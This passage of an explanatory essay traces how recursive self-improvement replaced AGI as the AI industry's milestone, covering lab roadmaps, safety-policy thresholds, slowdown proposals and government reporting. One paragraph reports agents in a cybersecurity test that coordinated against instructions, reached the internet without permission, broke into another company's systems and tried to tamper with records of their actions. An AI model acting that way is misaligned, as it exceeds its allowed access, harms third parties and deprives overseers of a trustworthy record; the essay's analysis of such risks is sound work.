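Scoring by domain raises its own disagreements. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging the domains lets great strength in one hide the absence of another. The choice of average greatly affects reports of progress but matters less for the final verdict, since an AI can't reach 100 percent with any ability missing. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero instead of 57 percent, because the model scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend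 publishing the whole profile, and warn that an AI with 90 percent overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. OpenAI's charter requires a high degree of autonomy, so an AI that answered every question well but never carried out a project by itself could meet the definition without meeting the charter's.

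### Why the term lost its use

Because AI systems had uneven abilities, AGI had no obvious date of arrival. New tests didn't settle the date either, because developers could reach high scores in ways that left open whether a system was AGI. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia announced a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out for itself. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia had run Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold with lasting memory and a supervisor that intervened when the agent kept repeating itself. The score rose from about 30 to 100 percent with no change to the model's weights.

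François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself. The result also raises the question of whether the "AI" is the model alone or includes the scaffold, without which it can't remember what it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. However, a customer who wants a job done may not care whether the memory is in the model or the scaffold.

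Since at least 2023, people have claimed that AGI already exists. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made the claim in an essay, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. 新智元 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that the industry had achieved AGI for many tasks, a qualification that drops most of what "general" used to mean.

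OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent claim about AGI's arrival on 3 September 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A year earlier, the same announcement could have put billions of dollars at stake. But when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

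Some of the researchers who had first used the term disagreed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argued that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Both men disagreed with Brockman about which abilities should count, though neither disputed what Astra could do.

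### What the lab leaders say now

In January 2025, the same month he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Altman said AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. OpenAI had by then divided progress into five levels, and he noted that each would count as AGI to some people. He made his better-known remark that August, soon after GPT-5 came out, when he told CNBC, "I think it’s not a super useful term." Newsio (2025) reports the interview and gives as the reason that rapid advances had made the concept harder to define.

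Goldman gives nearly the opposite reason, that people in the industry stopped talking about AGI because GPT-5 had disappointed them and progress seemed slower than promised. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, accused Altman of trying to avoid regulation. Altman's January remark shows that his objection was not just an excuse for GPT-5. But talk of AGI returned with stronger models in 2026, which suggests that companies use the word more when they have something impressive to sell.

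Altman has not settled on one position since. *Our principles*, which Altman (2026) published the day before the Microsoft clause ended, still says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. But it uses the term only twice, compared with 12 times in the shorter charter, and does not define it. Axios quotes him as saying that July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." 新智元 reports that in an August interview he gave the end of 2026 as his date for AGI. Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before Astra's launch, but the blog appears to be automated, so it is weak evidence that he said this.

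He has been more consistent about the trend. In 2025 he said that the year someone declares "AGI victory" matters much less than steady progress (AI Magazine, 2025). If he is right, AGI is a poor milestone even with a perfect definition, because nothing in particular happens on the day a model meets it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long disliked the term AGI and used "powerful AI" instead in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Fortune (2026) reports that he kept that phrase in a January 2026 essay, in which he wrote that such systems might arrive within one to two years and compared them to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Axios reports that he prefers "the AI exponential" to "the singularity". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, still uses the term AGI. In August 2026 he gave up daily control of the lab to focus on AGI's future, and he has said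 that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity".

### AGI without acceleration

AGI would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration, though people often treat the two as one event. Treating them that way relies on the uncertain assumptions that a machine as capable as a person could do AI research and that research done by machines would speed up.

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject the first one. They define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and produce markedly better systems without human input, and they list it separately from AGI because it could come before or after. Their AGI matches a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't do frontier AI research. OpenAI's definition also allows for an AGI that can't do this research. Only a few thousand people do it at frontier companies, so an AI could outperform people at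 most economically valuable work without being able to replace those researchers.

An AGI might also cost too much to replace human researchers. If it needed $10,000 of computing power to do a day's research, a company would keep its researchers until the price fell.

The second step fails if the returns to research are too low, because each doubling of efficiency would then take longer than the last, even at an AGI laboratory.

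Unlike an AI that specialises in AI research, a general AI could also work in the rest of the economy and earn money for chips and data. That income could make AI progress accelerate when automated research alone would not, though acceleration wouldn't be guaranteed.

### Acceleration without AGI

An AI needs only the abilities that AI research uses. It could fail to recognise a rotated shape or judge which of two musical notes is higher, and still design better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues make this precise with their distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency then accelerates by itself if

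direct effect + (effect of efficiency on narrow capabilities × effect of narrow capabilities on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The direct effect measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The condition does not include broad capabilities, so the loop can run even if AI gets no better at nursing, management or law.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the product in brackets is 1. The total is then 1.3, and algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they continue to benefit from rising efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this, the percentage change in that benefit for each one percent rise in efficiency. If this term is −0.5, the total for broad capabilities is 0.8, and their growth slows.

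In this example, a one percent rise in efficiency at first raises broad capabilities by one percent. The table shows the example's growth rates as multiples of their starting values.

| Algorithmic efficiency has risen | Growth rate of efficiency | Growth rate of broad capabilities | Broad capabilities have risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 times | 0.87 times | 1.8-fold |
| 32-fold | 2.8 times | 0.5 times | 5.2-fold |
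| 1,024-fold | 8 times | 0.25 times | 6.9-fold |

With these numbers, broad capabilities can rise at most about 7.4-fold, however efficient the algorithms become. People inside the laboratory would see an explosion even as progress gradually faded for its customers.

The numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect a similar pattern. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while practical work may require data that better algorithms can't supply. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include AI research, mathematics, software and games, because a program can check the results, and it might produce new materials through computational chemistry. The economic effects would be real but very uneven.

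Such an acceleration would also be more fragile. If broad capabilities barely improved, AI companies would earn little extra money from their better algorithms, and they would depend on investors to pay for more chips. Any shortage of compute for experiments would then be harder to overcome.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is a simplification, and that narrow gains could spill over into other fields. In their example, an AI used only to raise benchmark scores discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its own weights while in use. Such an algorithm could help with almost any job and bring AGI much closer. It would address the largest gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5, which could not store new memories, and the problem Bach complains about, that AI needs to read too much.

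It is less clear whether an AI would make that discovery. Cunningham and colleagues think research agents might keep finding small improvements to benchmark scores without producing breakthroughs of this kind. In tests of research skill, models have so far mostly recombined known methods. But a program can measure learning speed. ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently an agent learns an unfamiliar game, so a narrow research loop could aim directly at faster learning. An AI that learned quickly would still need experience of real jobs, and it couldn't get that experience in a hospital or a court as quickly as it could in a game.

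Erdil's argument for broad automation implies that AGI and the automation of AI research would arrive at about the same time. If research requires nearly all the abilities that other work does, an AI that could take over AI research would already be close to AGI.

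## How recursive self-improvement became the milestone

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, a viewer asked Sam Altman when AGI would happen. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that OpenAI's goal was to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He wanted to define that goal rather than find a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. Few people in the industry have replaced one milestone with the other so openly. Over the next year, other companies, investors and reporters also took up recursive self-improvement, for various reasons and often with different meanings.

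### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap with two target dates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI would have a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, which would speed up human research significantly, and a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. Altman called the intern date "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

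On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research under human direction and can handle jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days.

By that definition the claim is believable. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. The agents still needed supervision, as interns do. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

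However, OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. In its 2025 roadmap, OpenAI had also promised a significant speedup of research, which is harder to check. It says only that its figures fit many employees' impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating their work.

Such figures are easy to misread. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents produced more than three days of research output for every day people worked. OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

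OpenAI has also changed its description of the 2028 target. In the 2025 roadmap the automated researcher was fully autonomous, but in the September 2026 post it works under human supervision. Adding supervision may be a safety precaution or a way of making the target easier to reach. The post gives no test for whether OpenAI has reached it.

### What the companies wrote

By December 2025 OpenAI was describing its safety work in terms of RSI. *Hello World*, the post that launched OpenAI's blog for research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, singles out AI capable of recursive self-improvement as a subject of that research. A footnote raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to such systems. The post ends with a hope for "safe and broadly beneficial AGI", so OpenAI had adopted RSI without giving up the older term.

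In February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it described as its first "that was instrumental in creating itself". Futurism's *Creation Myth* answers "Not quite" to the question of whether this was recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, so the work was only partly automated. Policy analysts were already interested in the idea. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) notes that the think tank published Part I on the day OpenAI released the model.

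In his essay *Automating AI Research* (4 May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic based his forecast about fully automated AI research in 2028 mainly on public papers and benchmarks. He thought AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. He did not think it could yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it might not need to. He expected someone to show within a year or two that a model could train its successor from start to finish, at least among models well behind the frontier, which are much cheaper to build.

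The same week, the Anthropic Institute, a research group that Clark heads, published an agenda containing the phrase "intelligence explosion". Axios noted that the phrase had long been associated with AI safety circles and now appeared in an official company document. The institute also asks in the agenda how to run a "fire drill" for such an event to test how laboratory leaders, company boards and governments would make decisions.

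OpenAI and Anthropic made their most prominent statements two days apart. On 2 June, OpenAI published a proposal for American legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which suggests that RSI may become the defining safety and governance challenge of the coming decade. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, with its stricter definition and its data on code. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that it was best to "socialize the concept" and that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to understand it before they began hearing about it in earnest.

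In September 2026, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI was focusing its research on RSI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He compared this with the company's decision, around 2017, to bet on ever more computing power. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but considered RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. This choice is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its public statements, because it meant giving up some progress in mathematics. Pachocki added that he was not recommending that the field as a whole greatly accelerate AI research.

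### Start-ups and headlines

Investors had begun to fund the idea months before the June statements. In January 2026 Richard Socher, who ran the search company You.com, told Axios that he was founding a company to pursue recursive self-improvement. "AI is code, and AI can code," he said. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* cites a report that he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of around $4 billion. By May his company, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised $500 million, according to Clark. Clark also mentions Mirendil, a start-up that aims to build "systems that excel at AI R&D". The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence, founded by the former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, uses AI to design the chips that later AI will run on.

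Well-known researchers also changed jobs to work on recursive self-improvement. Axios reported in August that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, had left to lead such work at OpenAI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop. The company plans to use money and computing power from Google to automate machine-learning research, and to apply its system first to its own AI designs.

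These moves show what investors and researchers believe, not whether they are right. The start-ups are also small for the task. Recursive Superintelligence's $500 million is a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Its investors are in effect betting that a good improvement loop can make up for having fewer chips, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*RSI Is the New AGI* dates the term's sudden popularity on social media to Anthropic's June paper. Despite its title, the article calls RSI a distant prospect, like AGI. Also in June, the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. The German news magazine Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that few ideas excited AI experts as much as RSI. On the day OpenAI published its September posts, Willison wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI", and noted that one of the posts never spelled out the abbreviation. Two weeks later the Associated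 Press published an explainer for general readers, which appeared in Fortune as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

### Safety policies that already used the idea

AI companies had made automated research a formal trigger in their safety policies well before the term "recursive self-improvement" became fashionable. These policies commit a company to extra precautions once its models reach certain abilities, and none of the three main policies uses AGI as a trigger. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included thresholds for automated research from its first version, in May 2024. Anthropic added one to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework first covered self-improvement under model autonomy, then made it a separate category in April 2025. A blog post, *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, interprets that change as a sign that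 OpenAI had begun a project to automate its research by then, although the evidence is circumstantial.

The table shows the thresholds in the 2025 versions.

| Policy | Who does the research | How fast AI progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI can fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, happen in one |
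| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": AI is worth as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": AI is a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |

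Either of OpenAI's two conditions is enough to reach "Critical", so the policies treat automating research and accelerating progress as separate events, though public discussion often conflates them. The policies also differ on how much acceleration is alarming. A company that doubled its pace would roughly meet Anthropic's condition and Google DeepMind's example, but would fall far short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's condition.

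Google DeepMind's 2024 version had given a different example, a tripling of algorithmic progress. The two examples may be nearly equivalent, since Cotra calculated that doubling overall progress might require algorithms to improve three times as fast. Google DeepMind also warned in that version that full automation might lead to hyperbolic growth, a curve that would reach infinity in a finite time.

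Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, reaching "High" in self-improvement required better security, and reaching "Critical" required a halt to development until the company had adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an AI research intern and also reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored below its indicator for "High". These can both be true, because the policy defines "High" by comparison with a mid-career engineer, who is much more useful than an intern.

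Anthropic's 2025 policy called for stronger protection of model weights and a written argument that the company had controlled the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitments, giving up its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". The new policy promises transparency and precautions that match those of rivals.

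The policy kept a threshold for a doubling of progress, which Anthropic can meet by either observing the doubling or expecting it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled. Letting a company reach a milestone by forecasting it is sensible for a warning system, because the system is meant to prompt action before the event.

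These policies are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under a California law and a European Union code of practice.

### Calls to slow down

When Anthropic published its June paper, it also proposed that the world have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Anthropic would take part only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions, and it wanted a reliable way to check that they had.

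Many people doubted that this was serious. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Anthropic's chief executive wanted to continue at full speed, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Days earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

The proposal seemed less abstract after July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of control during a cybersecurity test. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents, told to work separately, coordinated on an improvised message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks.

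In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until laboratories shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, committed the company to working on common rules for when development should slow or stop. The following weekend, several AI leaders joined a call to slow the technology down, according to Fortune.

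Kahn points out a circularity in Pachocki's position. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI, so the danger from powerful AI becomes a reason to build more powerful AI. The argument has some force because other developers may build dangerous systems anyway, but every laboratory can make the same argument about the others.

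Another difficulty is that restricting one model may do little to slow research unless someone also decides what happens to its chips. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models for security reasons, and its own data show that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59 percent within a week. But researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

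### Why governments would want to see inside

Chan and colleagues argue that governments need information before they can decide on a slowdown or any other response. AI companies use their best research systems internally first, so the automation of AI research could advance far before outsiders noticed. Existing reporting laws either don't cover this internal use adequately or don't specify which figures to report, and companies' voluntary disclosures are incomplete.

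The paper proposes standard reports for three purposes. To judge whether an explosion is likely, governments would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, because estimates of *r* depend on that division. To notice one starting, they would need to know the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms are improving. To judge the risk of losing control, they would need to know how companies supervise their AI researchers and what has gone wrong.

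Pachocki and Clark are among the co-authors asking for this scrutiny. An OpenAI employee discussing *Research acceleration* warned that by default RSI would "only be seen inside a few frontier AI labs". The Georgetown workshop report by Toner and colleagues also supports targeted reporting, but cautions that badly designed requirements could backfire.

### Why the milestone changed

RSI may have displaced AGI as a milestone because it seems easier to measure, as Altman's answer in the livestream suggests. Companies can count the share of code that AI writes or the hours that agents run, but these measure only pieces of RSI, and researchers can measure pieces of general intelligence too. Nobody has a reliable measure of whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. OpenAI told lawmakers in June that it lacked reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI, and the Institute for Security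 and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, observes that the measures the proposal relies on do not yet exist.

RSI may also have seemed nearer, or at least easier to picture. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers were working with agents all day, and some people were saying that AGI had already arrived, so a company that wanted to talk about the future needed a milestone that had not been reached. Daily experience with agents probably explains why so many people found OpenAI's goal credible a few months after it was announced, but it can't explain why OpenAI chose that goal, because the company set its targets in October 2025, before its typical researcher used agents much.

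Danger better explains where the milestone came from. Worries about runaway improvement go back to Good, and the safety policies included automated research while executives were still predicting AGI. RSI also carries a specific risk, that people will lose the ability to correct AI because they no longer take part in building it. In Clark's example of how small errors could add up, an alignment method that is 99.9 percent accurate in each generation is about 95 percent accurate after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. This assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, which is more likely if AI does all the work.

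Critics think RSI became the milestone because it raises money. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the RSI "hype train". When Anthropic's June paper came out, the company was valued at $965 billion and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of using safety fears to bring in regulation that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. In November Willison quoted a text in which Anthropic presents "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same chips, as a competitive advantage that is hard to copy. Anthropic expects these gains to come faster as it approaches RSI, because Claude will be able to find them by itself.

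Anthropic thus describes the same process as a danger and as an advantage. It could be both, because a process that let one company get far ahead of everyone else would be valuable to its owners and worrying to other people, partly for the same reason. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw some marketing in the June paper along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Money explains why start-ups adopted the term so quickly, but not why it appeared in safety policies two years earlier, when it impressed few investors.

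More practically, forecasters prefer RSI because it is a mechanism by which AI improves, so evidence about it bears directly on how capable later systems will be. Reaching AGI, which is a level of ability, doesn't determine what happens next. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, studies RSI to find out whether AI progress will accelerate.

### How far AGI has been displaced

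The term AGI is still in common use. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said that "AGI has already been achieved", and *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) still called it the most important term in tech. OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" three days before the company published its September posts on RSI, which use both terms. *Research acceleration* opens with the hope that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and Pachocki lists a "personal AGI" for everyone among OpenAI's three main aims.

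The terms are now used differently. In the body of *Research acceleration*, "AGI" appears twice, both times as a distant benefit, while "RSI" appears six times, mostly as something whose progress the company should track, report or make safe. "Superintelligence" also remains in use, usually for the expected result of recursive self-improvement, and one of the best-funded start-ups in the field put both ideas in its name.

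RSI has therefore displaced AGI mainly as the event that companies set dates for and regulators might monitor, while AGI remains a mission and a slogan. Helen Toner, who led the Georgetown report, would like to retire the term AGI altogether. She argues that it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways (Toner, 2026).

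The new milestone has not convinced everyone either. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that he was not as "RSI pilled" as some others. Giansiracusa sees the growing share of AI-written code as a sign that the technology is helpful, not as a great leap. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years people had used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In his view, attempts to have AI train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

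### Whether RSI is better defined

During 2026, people used RSI for at least four different things:

| Source | What RSI means | Is it happening? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, January | Models that keep learning after their training ends | Laboratories are exploring it |
| OpenAI, 2 June | AI accelerates the development of AI | There are early signs |
| Anthropic, 4 June | AI designs and builds its own successor without people | Not yet |
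| Lehane of OpenAI, 9 September | AI systems independently drive one generation after another | No |

The January meaning, usually called continual learning, differs most from the others. A model that learned an office's filing system on the job would improve itself without helping to build better AI.

OpenAI changed what it meant by RSI within a hundred days. In September Lehane wrote that AI was accelerating parts of AI research, but that this "is not recursive self-improvement". It would have counted as RSI under OpenAI's June usage, and AI had, if anything, moved closer to RSI since then. The looser meaning had suited a proposal that asked Congress to pay attention, but OpenAI had just promised not to pursue RSI until it was safe, and the stricter meaning suited that promise better.

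Readers have noticed the vagueness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, published a post about Anthropic's June paper in his newsletter. In the comments, one reader called RSI "as nebulously defined as Intelligence and AGI", and another summed up the case for it as "lines of code go up". These are only comments by members of the public, but the complaint about definitions is fair.

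RSI is easier to define precisely than AGI, though. People disagree about which of many abilities count toward AGI and how to weigh them. Disagreements about RSI are mostly about how much of the work AI does and whether progress speeds up as a result, and a speaker can specify both in a sentence. The safety policies do this with conditions that someone could in principle test, such as a doubled rate of progress.

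Recursive self-improvement has some of the same ambiguity as AGI. Whether progress has doubled depends on the scale used to measure it. To tell whether AI caused the doubling, a company has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. "Without people" is also unclear while people pay for the chips and approve the training runs.

OpenAI's board once had the power to declare that the company had achieved AGI, and AI companies still judge for themselves when they have crossed their thresholds for automated research. Outside checks such as METR's assessment of Anthropic have begun, but they depend on the companies' cooperation.
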